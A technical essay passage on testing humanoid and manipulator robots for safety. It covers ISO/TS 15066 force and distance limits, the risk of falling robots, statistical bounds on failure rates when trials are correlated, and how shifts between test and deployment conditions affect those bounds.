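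Complete recordings would help, but contact is hard to judge from video. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested how well AI models recognise present and imminent collisions in short clips. The best model scored 56% and an expert human 74% on a measure that penalises both missed collisions and false alarms.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

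Safety standards largely avoid the need to predict what people will do. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One approach limits how hard the robot can hit someone, and another makes it slow down or stop before anyone can reach it.

For the first approach, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a mass on a spring. If *F* is the permitted force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m* the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, the highest permitted speed is

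*v* = *F* / √(*km*), where 1/*m* = 1/*m*(body part) + 1/*m*(robot)

For a brief impact to the chest, the specification permits 280 N and assumes a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. A robot with an effective mass of 12 kg could therefore move at up to 0.58 m/s. The same calculation gives about 1.4 m/s for a hand, which is light and moves out of the way. The specification limits pressure separately, since a narrow edge hurts more than a broad pad at the same force. A robot holding a knife can be dangerous well below these speeds.

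The second approach adds up how far the person and the robot could travel before the robot stops. ISO/TS 15066 assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure the person's speed. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a halt in another 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 m and the robot covers 0.25 m. The system must therefore trigger the stop when the person is at least 0.89 m away, plus an allowance for sensor errors and outstretched arms.

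Both calculations apply however often people approach and whatever their reasons. The exposure rate *w* cannot exceed 1, so if the limits keep the conditional failure rate *r* low enough, harm stays rare even if people learn to trust the robot and reach in during every episode. This holds only if the stop works when needed and the assumptions about people's bodies and speed are correct. A child running at 3 m/s, for example, would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds above, more than the whole distance.

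The pressure limits may be too high for children, because they come from tests in which researchers pressed on 100 adult volunteers until it began to hurt. Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 N. ISO/TS 15066 permits 110 N of sustained force on an adult's abdomen and twice that in a brief impact. A 100 N kick would be within both limits, which is hard to reconcile with the boy doubling over in pain. He may have been much more vulnerable than an adult, or the force may have been much higher than the published figure.

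### Slow arms and falling robots

Developers can object that these limits make robots too slow to be worth using. An arm that could move at 1.5 m/s but has to stay below 0.58 m/s takes about 2.6 times as long to cover the same distance. The usual answer is that the arm needs to slow down only when somebody is near. If somebody is near 5% of the time, its average speed falls by about 3%, which would make little difference in a warehouse. In a busy shop where somebody is near 60% of the time, it falls by 37%. The objection is therefore much stronger where people are most likely to interfere.

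Falling is a harder problem because the usual protective action may cause it. An arm bolted to a table can stop safely by braking its motors, but a two-legged robot collapses if it loses power. A 32 kg robot whose centre of mass drops half a metre releases about 157 joules, while the chest impact permitted above involves about 1.6 joules. Only part of the robot's energy would reach a person underneath, but even a tenth would be about ten times the permitted amount.

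The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, including legged ones. It was still a working draft in 2025. Neither it nor ISO 10218 is aimed at robots that perform for the public.

Distance can still protect people from a fall. A robot 1.3 m tall can hit someone at least 1.3 m away when it topples, and further if it stumbles first. At a show, the organisers can put up a barrier beyond that distance. This would also have prevented the kick in Xinjiang, whether the robot's movements were learned, programmed or remotely controlled. At home, people cannot stay two metres from a robot that is supposed to hand them things. To protect them, a developer would have to make the robot much lighter, give it a base that stays upright without power, or show that it almost never falls, including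 when a child pulls its arm.

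## When trials are not independent

To show that a humanoid almost never falls, a developer would probably put one robot in one room and push it thousands of times. The usual bound on the failure rate assumes that the last trial is as informative as the first. But if the floor in that room has good grip, the robot is less likely to fall in every trial, and the developer learns much less about other floors than they would from the same number of independent trials.

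The *effective number of trials* is the number of independent trials that would give as much information as the trials that were run. For 3,000 trials without a failure, it can be anywhere from one to 3,000.

### What robot trials share

Most tests use one robot or a few. *Learning from Fleet Experience* notes that even robots of the same model can differ in their hardware, calibration and execution. A single robot also changes during a long test. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes stations where robot arms test policies around the clock. A trained model classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and a second policy puts the objects back. The researchers ran one policy 450 times over about 11 hours, in nine batches of 50. Scores were steady for the first seven batches but fell after about eight hours, probably because the arm's motors had overheated. The late trials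 therefore shared a cause of failure that was absent earlier.

Trials in one room share its lighting, background and furniture. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed all eight trials from the same starting arrangements, a problem that another thousand trials in the old layout would not have revealed. If the reorganisation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 successes falling in the first 20 of the 28 trials would have been about 1 in 480.

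Repeated trials with the same objects in the same positions also tend to have the same outcome. Before the reorganisation, the shirt-folding policy had succeeded in all 15 trials from three starting arrangements, but in only three of ten trials from two others. Those 25 trials are closer to a sample of five for predicting how the policy would do with new arrangements, because they cover only five arrangements.

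The way the scene is reset can also make trials dependent. An operator may always turn a cup's handle the same way without noticing. Automatic resets can fail. If a drawer stays open after one trial, for example, a policy may get credit in the next for opening it. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials and found that their system had wrongly recorded three as successes because the reset had failed.

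Gradual wear, a torn gripper pad or a patch of low sun moving across the table mainly causes correlation between the results of consecutive trials. Sharing a room or a set of objects causes correlation between all the trials in a session, however far apart they are, and so needs a different model.

### Runs of failures

In 1973 the statistician Jerome Klotz published a model of trials in which each outcome depends on the one before. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this model to software that has passed a long test. The model's two parameters are the failure rate, *x*, and the probability, λ, that a failure is followed by another failure.

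These two numbers determine how often a failure follows a success. A trial can fail after a failure, with probability *x*λ, or after a success. The two probabilities have to add up to *x*, because the failure rate is the same for every trial:

*x* = *x*λ + (1 − *x*) × P(failure after success)

so

P(failure after success) = (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*)

For *n* trials to succeed, the first has to succeed, and then a success has to follow a success *n* − 1 times. The probability of a test without failures is therefore

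(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *x*, a failure does not change the chance of another, and the formula reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ, the result for independent trials.

Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *x* gives the zero-failure bound. When *x* is small, the first factor is close to 1 and the logarithm of the bracket is close to −(1 − λ)*x*. The bound is then approximately

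*x* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − λ)]

This is the independent bound, 3/*n*, multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). The table gives exact solutions for 3,000 trials.

| Probability λ that a failure follows a failure | Average length of a run of failures | Upper 95% bound on failure rate | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *x* (independent) | 1 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20% | about 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0% | about 300 |
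| 0.99 | 100 | 8.8% | 32 |
| 1 | Never ends | 95% | 1 |

The multiplier 1/(1 − λ) is also the average length of a run of failures. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can conclude that runs start at most about once in 1,000 trials. If runs average ten failures, the failure rate could be ten times that, or 1%. Multiplying by 1/(1 − λ) gives too high a figure as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.99, it gives 10% instead of 8.8%.

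At λ = 1, the robot fails either every trial or none. Suppose a gripper lifts the same dry cup 3,000 times with the same force. If the first lift succeeds, so will the other 2,999. The upper bound on the failure rate is 95% because the robot might drop 19 cups out of 20, and the tester might have happened to pick the one it can lift.

A developer can use this result to decide how quickly someone must notice a fault. If a robot stops after its first failure and stays stopped until someone fixes the cause, each run contains one failure and the bound remains 0.1%. If a dirty lens goes unnoticed for 50 failed deliveries on average, the failure rate could be nearly 5% even though the same test had no failures. The result covers only faults that could have begun during the test.

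The Klotz model also assumes that the link between neighbouring trials never changes. As Salako and Zhao point out, it cannot represent a software update that adds or removes faults, or difficult conditions that return at certain times. Low sun that reaches the kitchen every evening is one such condition.

### Thirty sessions of 100 trials

Suppose instead that a team runs its 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100, each with a different robot, room and set of objects, and that no trial fails. The sessions are independent, but all the trials within a session have the same setup.

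Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two trials in the same session. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that one trial fails given that another in the same session has failed. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 trials overall. Even when ρ is only 0.05, a single failure would raise the chance of failure in each of the session's other trials to about 1 in 20, roughly 50 times the overall rate.

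If all 3,000 trials are independent, the bound is 0.10%. At the other extreme, where every trial in a session must have the same outcome, each session counts as one trial and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

A *beta-binomial model* lies between these. It gives each session its own failure rate and describes how the rates vary with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Within a session, trials are independent at that session's rate. For an average failure rate *x* and a correlation ρ, the two parameters of the beta distribution are *x*(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − *x*)(1/ρ − 1). With ρ = 0.05, these are 19*x* and 19(1 − *x*), and the chance that a session of 100 trials has no failures is

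∏ (from *j* = 0 to 99) [1 − 19*x* / (19 + *j*)]

Raising this to the power of 30 and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives *x* = 0.28%. In the product, the first trial in a session counts fully, the 20th half as much, and the 100th about a sixth as much. Together, the 3,000 trials provide as much evidence as about 1,060 independent ones.

The *design effect* is a shortcut from survey statistics. When trials come in groups of *m*, correlation multiplies the variance of the average result by

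1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For sessions of 100 trials and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Dividing 3,000 trials by 5.95 gives an effective sample size of 504, and the zero-failure bound for 504 trials is 0.59%. This is twice the beta-binomial result for the same correlation.

To see why they differ, consider how many sessions contain at least one failure. After 30 clean sessions, the upper bound on that share is 9.5%, whatever happens inside a session. The bound on the failure rate then depends on how many failures an affected session contains:

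bound on *x* = 9.5% × (average failures in an affected session) / 100

Affected sessions contain three failures on average in the beta-binomial model and 100 under total dependence. A correlation of 0.05 is consistent with different averages. It could come from a robot that fails at random in about 1 trial in 1,000 and also fails all 100 trials in 1 session in 19,000, in which case nearly all affected sessions contain a single failure. It could also come from a robot that never fails in nine sessions out of ten and fails in 5.5% of trials in the tenth.

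| Assumed pattern | Correlation within a session | Average failures in an affected session | Upper 95% bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 0 | 1.05 | 0.10% |
| Random failures and very rare breakdowns | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.28% |
| One session in ten is bad | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.52% |
| Design-effect shortcut | 0.05 | Not specified | 0.59% |
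| Total dependence | 1 | 100 | 9.5% |

The design effect can be a poor guide to a test in which nothing failed, because it describes variance. Large groups of failures heavily influence correlation, since variance grows with the square of their size, but the chance of a test without failures depends only on how often groups occur. In models that give each session its own fixed failure rate, no pattern with a correlation of 0.05 produces a bound above about 0.52% here, so the shortcut slightly overestimates the bound. The overestimate is larger in the Klotz model, where at λ = 0.9 correlation multiplies the variance of the failure count by about 19 but the zero-failure bound by only ten.

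### Estimating correlation without failures

All of these bounds depend on a value of λ or ρ, which testers cannot estimate from a test without failures. To estimate λ, they would need to count how often one failure followed another, and there are no failures to count. To estimate ρ, they would need to compare failure rates between sessions, but every session has an observed rate of zero. The 3,000 successes therefore give no indication of whether failures would occur one at a time or hundreds at a time.

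Statistical methods for grouped data don't solve this. A common one, the *cluster bootstrap*, repeatedly draws whole groups of results at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time to see how much it varies. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests a learned model of robot motion, resamples whole trajectories this way. Resampling individual values instead made the intervals narrower by a factor of 1.42 on average, about as if there were twice as much data. But the method works only when results vary. If no session contains a failure, every resample has a failure rate of zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

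A test record with no failures may even be a sign that the trials are correlated. A robot with a failure rate of 1% has almost no chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If λ is 0.99, its chance is 73%, because its failures come in long runs that the test can easily miss. If λ is 1, its chance is 99%. Salako and Zhao make the same point about a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. With total dependence, a system slightly worse than that target would pass a test of any length with a probability of 99.99%. They also suggest more ordinary reasons for a clean record, such as tests that are too easy or a checker that misses failures.

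Successful trials provide some evidence about whether trials in the same session are affected by shared conditions. A tester can record how long each attempt took, how hard the gripper squeezed and how abruptly the arm moved. If these measurements differ much more between sessions than within them, the setup is affecting the robot, and failures may well cluster by session too. If they don't, that is weaker evidence of independence, because a camera bracket that is about to come loose would not affect the timing until it did.

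Minor failures also help testers judge whether failures cluster, though they may have different causes from serious ones. Suppose the robot drops ten cups in 3,000 trials and never hits anybody. If all ten drops happened in one session, that would show that drops cluster, while a spread over ten sessions would suggest that they mostly don't. In either case, the tester still wouldn't know whether collisions with people cluster.

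The practical alternative is to report the bound for several degrees of dependence, or to say how much dependence there can be before a claim no longer holds. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the claim that a robot fails in less than 1% of episodes holds if failures come in runs that average no more than about ten episodes. Engineers can then discuss whether ten is realistic, using the time between inspections, the robot's ability to detect its own failures and the records of similar machines. Salako and Zhao include an assessor's doubts about independence in a Bayesian calculation.

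### When a success is more likely after a failure

Correlation can also be negative, so that a failure makes the next trial more likely to succeed. This happens if an operator checks the gripper after every failure, or if a test alternates difficult and easy cases. Salako and Zhao's example is a tester who mixes demands meant to stress the software with much less stressful ones.

Negative correlation barely changes a zero-failure bound. When λ is 0, its lowest possible value, a failure never immediately follows another, but with 3,000 trials this lowers the bound only from 0.0998% to 0.0997%. The change is small because a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials would almost never fail twice in a row even if its trials were independent. Positive correlation can have a much larger effect, since λ can rise from 0.001 to 1.

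Salako and Zhao found the same asymmetry in their calculations. After a test without failures, suspecting positive correlation could greatly reduce an assessor's confidence in the system, but changing how strongly the assessor suspected negative correlation had no visible effect. A long run without failures is also slightly less likely when correlation is negative, so it is, if anything, better evidence of a low failure rate.

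Repairs during a test can still mislead when failures occur. If an operator replaces a torn pad after one dropped cup, the test contains one failure. In a shop where nobody is watching, the same tear might cause 50 drops. Because the repair cut the run of failures short, the tester should count the one failure as the start of a run whose length in deployment is unknown.

Automatic repairs raise a related problem. Zhou and colleagues report that harsh contact with the scene often made the arm's motors fail. Their system restarts the motors, repeats the trial and leaves the interrupted attempt out of the score. This is reasonable for comparing how well policies open a drawer, but a developer who wants to know how often the robot hits things too hard would have to count the discarded attempts.

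### More sessions instead of longer ones

The surest way to reduce dependence among a fixed number of trials is to spread them over more setups. The table compares four failure-free tests, assuming that ρ stays at 0.05 within each session.

| Sessions | Trials per session | Total trials | Bound, beta-binomial | Bound, total dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.28% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 0.21% | 9.5% |
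| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.14% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.12% | 1.0% |

Doubling the length of every session requires another 3,000 trials and does not improve the total-dependence bound. Dividing the original 3,000 trials among 300 sessions gives a better result under both models. Using more sessions also makes the result less sensitive to the unknown correlation. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 30 with 30 sessions of 100 trials, and by a factor of about eight with 300 sessions of ten.

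If each new setup takes an hour and each trial two minutes, sessions of about 40 trials are most efficient under the beta-binomial model. In shorter sessions, too much of the testing time goes to setup, and in longer ones, too much goes to trials that add little information.

Each new session has to change the conditions that could cause shared failures. Running 300 sessions on different mornings with the same arm and table varies the daylight and perhaps the operator, but it still tests only one arm. If that arm's camera happens to sit at an unusually good angle, the robot will perform better in all 300 sessions. A tester with several robots, rooms and sets of objects should therefore test each robot in several rooms and use several sets of objects in each room.

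Resets can remove some of the dependence between neighbouring trials. The operator can draw each starting position at random instead of nudging objects back to roughly where they were, and can check that the scene is correct before the robot starts. Zhou and colleagues pause their tests for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool. A pause like this makes the trials more alike, but if the deployed robot will work ten-hour shifts, the test should include trials with hot motors.

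Random order helps when a test compares several policies or conditions. If all the dry-floor trials come before lunch and all the wet-floor trials after it, testers may mistake the effect of warm motors for an effect of the water. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) tests several versions of a policy from each starting arrangement, in random order, before moving on to the next arrangement, and the operator doesn't know which version is running. This ordering spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally over the versions, which makes the comparison fairer. But all the versions still share the same robot and room, so it doesn't increase the effective number of trials for a bound on any one version's failure rate.

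A tester can record the robot, room, operator, objects and time for every trial, along with any cleaning or repair. Someone who later suspects that a particular robot was unusual can then regroup the results, which would be impossible if the tester had recorded only a total of 3,000 successes.

### What robot evaluations do about dependence

Recent papers address dependence between trials mainly when they compare policies. *Mulligan* (2026), which collects training data from starting positions where a policy tends to fail, tests competing policies from the same positions. It interleaves their trials in one session, and the evaluator does not know which policy is running. On a marker-insertion task, the final policies succeeded in 21, 32 and 38 of 50 trials. Because the policies shared starting positions and a session, the differences cannot be due to easier positions or a change in lighting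 between sessions.

The paper also pools results from several rounds of training. For a cable-routing task, it counts 300 pairs of trials, but all six rounds used the same 50 starting positions. A position that suits one method in the first round probably also suits it in the second. The paper reports a pooled improvement of 6.0 percentage points with a *p*-value of 0.036, which may be too low if the six results from each position are correlated.

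Testing policies from the same starting positions can also complicate a comparison. Snyder and colleagues explain that if positions that are easy for one policy are hard for another, the difference between their scores varies more than it would with separate random positions. Using a test that doesn't account for this can lead to picking a winner too readily. For existing data, they suggest keeping only one randomly chosen policy's result from each position, which leaves about 25 trials per policy if four policies were tested from 100 positions. They consider this wasteful compared with drawing separate positions for each policy from the start. If the same positions are hard for every policy, which seems more common, sharing them makes the comparison more precise.

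Some papers group related trials before calculating uncertainty. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) averages the trials from five starting positions for each object and treats the object as one observation. *RoboRecover* (2026), a simulated test of how policies recover from errors, resamples 183 groups of related trajectories for its 200 scenarios on one platform. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which tests models that predict what happens next in a video, has 27,000 trials from 704 videos and resamples by video. Such calculations need enough groups. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* points out that four trajectories allow only 256 possible resamples and that the resulting intervals are unreliable. *HolidayFactory 1.0* gives a similar warning about tests with few runs.

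Evaluations that run without resets produce many more attempts, but from fewer separate starts. *ScaleEvals* (2026) lets five policies play with objects on four physical setups, with barriers to keep the objects within reach. Each policy has its own sessions, with the same initial scene and amount of time. Backgrounds can change between sessions, and the paper relies on large samples for each policy to balance this out. Large samples average out changes within a session, but averaging out a difference that lasts for a whole session, such as a bright window behind the table, would take more sessions per policy.

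Other teams keep conditions fixed. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a general robot model to particular humanoid tasks, runs 100 trials per task on fixed layouts, because small changes in object position, lighting or wear can make a task much harder. Fixed layouts make it easier to compare successive versions, but the results apply only to those layouts.

Testing at several sites addresses the problem more directly. *RoboArena* (2025) distributes real-world comparisons among evaluators. It assumes that each trial has one of several hidden difficulty levels and that the policies' results are independent given that level. However, it produces a ranking, which can be correct even when every policy has an unacceptable rate of rare failures.

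Even large projects test policies on few robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used up to 96 robots for training but only two others for evaluation, with 60 trials on each robot for every task and policy. If a policy had succeeded in all 120 trials of a task, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.5%, assuming independent trials. If each robot either always succeeded or always failed, the test would contain only two independent results, and the bound would be 78%. Spreading the same 120 trials across 12 robots would lower the 78% bound to 22%.

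## When deployment differs from the test conditions

Testing a policy on 12 robots instead of two gives a better idea of how it works on robots of that kind, but all 12 may be in the same dry, well-lit laboratory. If they are then deployed in restaurant kitchens, they will encounter steam, grease and wet floors far more often than in the test. A difference between the mix of conditions in testing and in deployment is called a *distribution shift*.

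Let *p* be the failure rate under the test mix and *q* the rate in deployment, with the same policy in both. Suppose condition *i* makes up a share *t*ᵢ of the test and has an exposure rate of *w*ᵢ in deployment. If the robot's conditional failure rate is *r*ᵢ, then

*p* = Σ *t*ᵢ*r*ᵢ and *q* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

For now, a condition includes everything about an episode that affects the chance of failure, even a film of grease on one handle. The failure rate under each condition is then the same in the test and in deployment, and only the share of episodes under each condition differs. Nobody could list conditions this detailed, but a limit on how much the shares differ still limits how far *q* can rise above *p*.

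### Three worst-case bounds

The *total variation distance*, δ, is the share of episodes that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. Suppose half the test trials use mugs and half use glasses, while 57% of deployment episodes involve mugs. Changing 7% of the trials from glasses to mugs would make the mixes equal, so δ is 0.07. Subtracting the two sums gives

*q* − *p* = Σ (*w*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ

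Conditions that are rarer in deployment than in the test cannot raise this difference. Each of the others adds at most *w*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ, because no failure rate exceeds 1, and these excesses add up to δ. Therefore

*q* ≤ *p* + δ

In the worst case, the robot fails in every one of the additional episodes.

The second measure, Γ, is the largest ratio between a condition's frequency in deployment and its frequency in the test. Mugs are 57/50 = 1.14 times as frequent in deployment and glasses are less frequent, so Γ is 1.14. Since every *w*ᵢ is at most Γ*t*ᵢ,

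*q* ≤ Γ*p*

A robot that fails only on greasy handles reaches this limit if greasy handles are Γ times as common in deployment.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, ε, averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio over deployment episodes:

ε = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*w*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of deployment from the test measures how much evidence one deployment episode gives, on average, that it came from deployment rather than the test. If two kinds of episode are equally common in the test but make up 57% and 43% of deployment, the divergence is 0.57 ln 1.14 + 0.43 ln 0.86, or about 0.01. At that rate, the evidence would take roughly 300 episodes to reach odds of 20 to 1.

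Someone who learns only whether each episode failed cannot have more evidence than someone who sees the whole episode. The divergence between the two failure rates is therefore at most ε:

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)] ≤ ε

The bound is the largest *q* that satisfies this inequality, which a computer can find by trying values. With ε = 0.01 and *p* = 1 in 1,000, the left side is 0.0097 when *q* is 0.008, which is just below ε, and 0.0118 when *q* is 0.009, which is above it. The deployment rate could therefore be as high as about 8 in 1,000. If *p* is 1 in a million, *q* could be about 1.6 in 1,000, nearly 1,600 times as high as *p*.

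| Failure rate in the test, *p* | Highest *q* if δ = 0.01 | Highest *q* if Γ = 10 | Highest *q* if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0001% | 0.001% | 0.16% |

A tester does not know *p*, but can put the upper 95% bound on *p* into any of the three formulas. The result is a 95% bound on *q* if the limit on the shift is correct.

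The rarer the claimed failure, the more a small shift in conditions affects the bound. Supporting the last row takes about 3 million failure-free trials, 1,000 times as many as the 3,000 needed for the second row. That extra testing lowers the bound in the δ column only from 1.1% to 1.0%, and the bound in the ε column by a factor of about five. Only the bound in the Γ column falls in proportion to the number of trials.

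A divergence of ε = 0.01 can describe a change from 50% to 57% mugs, which could not multiply any rate by 1,600. It can also describe a condition that rises from 1 in a million test trials to 1.6 in 1,000 deployment episodes while everything else keeps its proportions. The ε column allows for the second shift because ε alone does not distinguish it from the first. To keep a rate of 1 in a million below 1 in 100,000 in deployment, ε would have to be under about 0.000014. If mugs and glasses were the only difference, the share of mugs would then have to be within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%.

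### Differences too rare to measure

A developer who counts mugs in 1,000 test trials and 1,000 deployment episodes can estimate the share of mugs in each to within about three percentage points. But a greasy handle that appears in 1 of 10,000 episodes will probably be missing from both records. Each record is then compatible with any share up to about 0.3%, so the ratio of the two shares could have almost any value. Γ depends on this ratio and the divergence depends on its logarithm, so neither can be estimated reliably from these records. The uncertainty in δ is limited, but even 0.3 percentage points is 30 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

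Finding a rare condition takes about as many trials as ruling out a rare failure. The chance that a condition with exposure rate *w* appears at least once in *n* random trials is 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

*n* ≈ 3/*w*

Testers need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of encountering a condition that occurs in 1 episode out of 1,000. At two minutes per trial, that takes 100 hours. If there are 20 such conditions, occurring independently, testers need about 6,000 trials to have a 95% chance of encountering all of them.

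A tester who meets a condition once learns little about how often the robot fails in it. Suppose the condition occurs in a fraction *w* = 0.001 of trials, and the robot fails in a fraction *r* = 0.3 of those. The robot will probably succeed the first time it meets the condition. The tester needs about 3/(*wr*), or 10,000, trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure under the condition, and about 15,700 trials for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least ten times, which is enough for a rough estimate of *r*.

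A tester who can produce a condition on purpose does not have to run many random trials to encounter it. Those trials are needed for conditions that nobody has listed, and they find such conditions only if they are run where the conditions can occur. In a laboratory where nobody cooks, *w* is zero for a greasy handle, so no number of trials will produce one.

If a condition occurs in deployment but never in the test, Γ and the divergence are both infinite. Γ is infinite because the condition's deployment frequency is divided by a test frequency of zero. Only δ stays finite, because the condition adds just its exposure rate to δ.

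Γ can be infinite even when a condition is harmless. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compared four kinds of policy on an SO-101 arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. In the main comparison, the light at the front camera was between 117 and 394 lux. A shop lit to 500 lux is outside that range, so Γ is infinite and the comparison gives no bound for the shop. But the training demonstrations took place at about 500 lux, so the policies might well work better there.

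### Testing by condition

These worst cases may be too pessimistic, because they allow all the additional episodes to fall on whatever the robot does worst, while real shifts are often harmless. Vincent and colleagues tested how colour changes alone affected five simulated manipulation policies. A lime-green can on a beige floor seriously reduced one policy's performance, and a recoloured square reduced another's, but a blue cube did little harm to a third.

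They also tested a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup on an otherwise empty table. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials when another red object was added, and in 38 of 50 when objects of other colours were added. Neither setting has any scenes in common with the empty table, so δ is 1 for both and the first formula allows a failure rate of 100%. The 50 trials in each setting give far more useful bounds. At 95% confidence, the robot succeeds at least 64% of the time with objects of other colours and at least 3.5% of the time with another red object.

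A developer can extend this approach to a whole deployment by testing each condition separately and then weighting the results by how often the conditions occur in use. Suppose a delivery robot has no failures in 2,000 trials on dry floors and three in 40 trials on wet floors, and that 2% of floors in use are wet. The estimated failure rate is

0.98 × 0/2,000 + 0.02 × 3/40 = 0.15%

For an upper bound, the developer calculates one bound for each condition. If each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, the chance that either is too low is at most 5%. At that level, the bound is 0.18% for dry floors and 20.4% for wet ones, so with 95% confidence

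*q* ≤ 0.98 × 0.18% + 0.02 × 20.4% = 0.59%

Wet floors account for more than two thirds of this bound, mainly because 40 trials leave the failure rate on them so uncertain. The 2% share of episodes with wet floors is also an estimate. If it comes from 20 such episodes in a log of 1,000, allowing for that uncertainty too raises the bound to about 0.9%.

Treating all the trials as one test would give a lower figure. Three failures in 2,040 trials give an upper bound of 0.38%, which is valid here because wet floors made up about 2% of the test as well. The advantage of separate results appears when the robot goes somewhere else. At a site where 10% of floors are wet, the bound of 0.38% no longer applies, but the same trials still support several others:

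| Method | Shift from the test to a site with 10% wet floors | Upper 95% bound on *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | δ = 0.08 | 8.4% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | ε = 0.086 | 5.1% |
| Separate bounds, reweighted | 10% wet, 90% dry | 2.2% |
| Frequency ratio | Γ = 5.1 | 1.9% |

The frequency ratio gives a slightly lower bound than reweighting because it uses a single count of failures, whereas reweighting allows for sampling error in each group separately. Reweighting does better with more wet trials, and 30 failures in 400 would lower its bound to about 1.2%. Reweighting also gives an estimate of the failure rate, 0.75% for this site, which the worst-case formulas cannot provide.

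All four bounds assume that the conditional failure rates are the same in deployment as in the test. This was true by definition when the conditions were detailed enough to include every film of grease, but "wet" and "dry" are much coarser. If the tester used clean water and the kitchen floors are soapy, the robot might fail on 30% of wet floors instead of 7.5%. If 2% of floors are wet, these failures alone would bring *q* to 0.6%, above the bound of 0.59%, even though the developer counted everything correctly.

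The tests with a black scene camera showed an even larger difference between two laboratories. Dividing "wet" into water, soap and oil would make the assumption more likely to hold, but it would leave fewer trials for each. After 20 trials on soapy floors with no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate there is still 14%.

The listed conditions must also cover every deployment episode. If 0.5% of episodes involve something outside the list, such as a floor covered in broken glass, the developer has no evidence about those episodes and has to allow for failure in all of them. This raises the bound at the first site from 0.59% to about 1.1%. This is the total variation bound again, applied only to the episodes the test left out.

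### Guarantees that allow for a shift

Several methods give mathematical guarantees of a robot's performance, which also depend on a link between the test and deployment. Vincent and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the environment where the trials took place. In an earlier paper, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) bound a robot's real failure rate using simulated trials. They assume that the real rate exceeds the simulated rate by no more than a chosen amount, and add that amount to the ordinary upper bound.

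Vincent, Feldman and Schwager tested the bound on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting position varied. Whenever the failure rate rose by no more than the chosen margin, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed. They acknowledge that the margin may be hard to choose. For a test that records only success and failure, the margin is a limit on *q* − *p*, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

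One general measure of shift compares the distributions of a performance score in testing and deployment, and counts only changes towards worse performance. A repainted wall therefore doesn't make the assessment more pessimistic if the robot performs as before. But the developer still needs trials or other evidence from the new setting to tell how much performance will change.

#### PAC-Bayes control

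*PAC-Bayes* methods, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", provide a guarantee as part of training. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots. The developer first assigns a probability to every possible policy, before seeing any data. Training then shifts the probabilities towards policies that do well in *N* example environments, and the robot draws its policy from the new probabilities. With confidence 1 − α,

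average failure rate in new environments ≤ training failure rate + √{[*K* + ln(2√*N*/α)] / (2*N*)}

*K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. It penalises training that changes the probabilities a lot to fit the examples, because the resulting policies may work only in those examples.

The guarantee assumes that the example environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. In a simulation of a wheeled robot avoiding obstacles, 100 training environments gave an upper bound of 17.8% on the collision rate at 99% confidence, and the actual rate was about 8.7%. With 10,000 environments, the bound was 9.6% and the actual rate was 8.3%. Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% in environments like its 1,000 simulated ones. It completed 18 of 20 physical trials, which is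 consistent with the guarantee but also with a failure rate as high as 28%.

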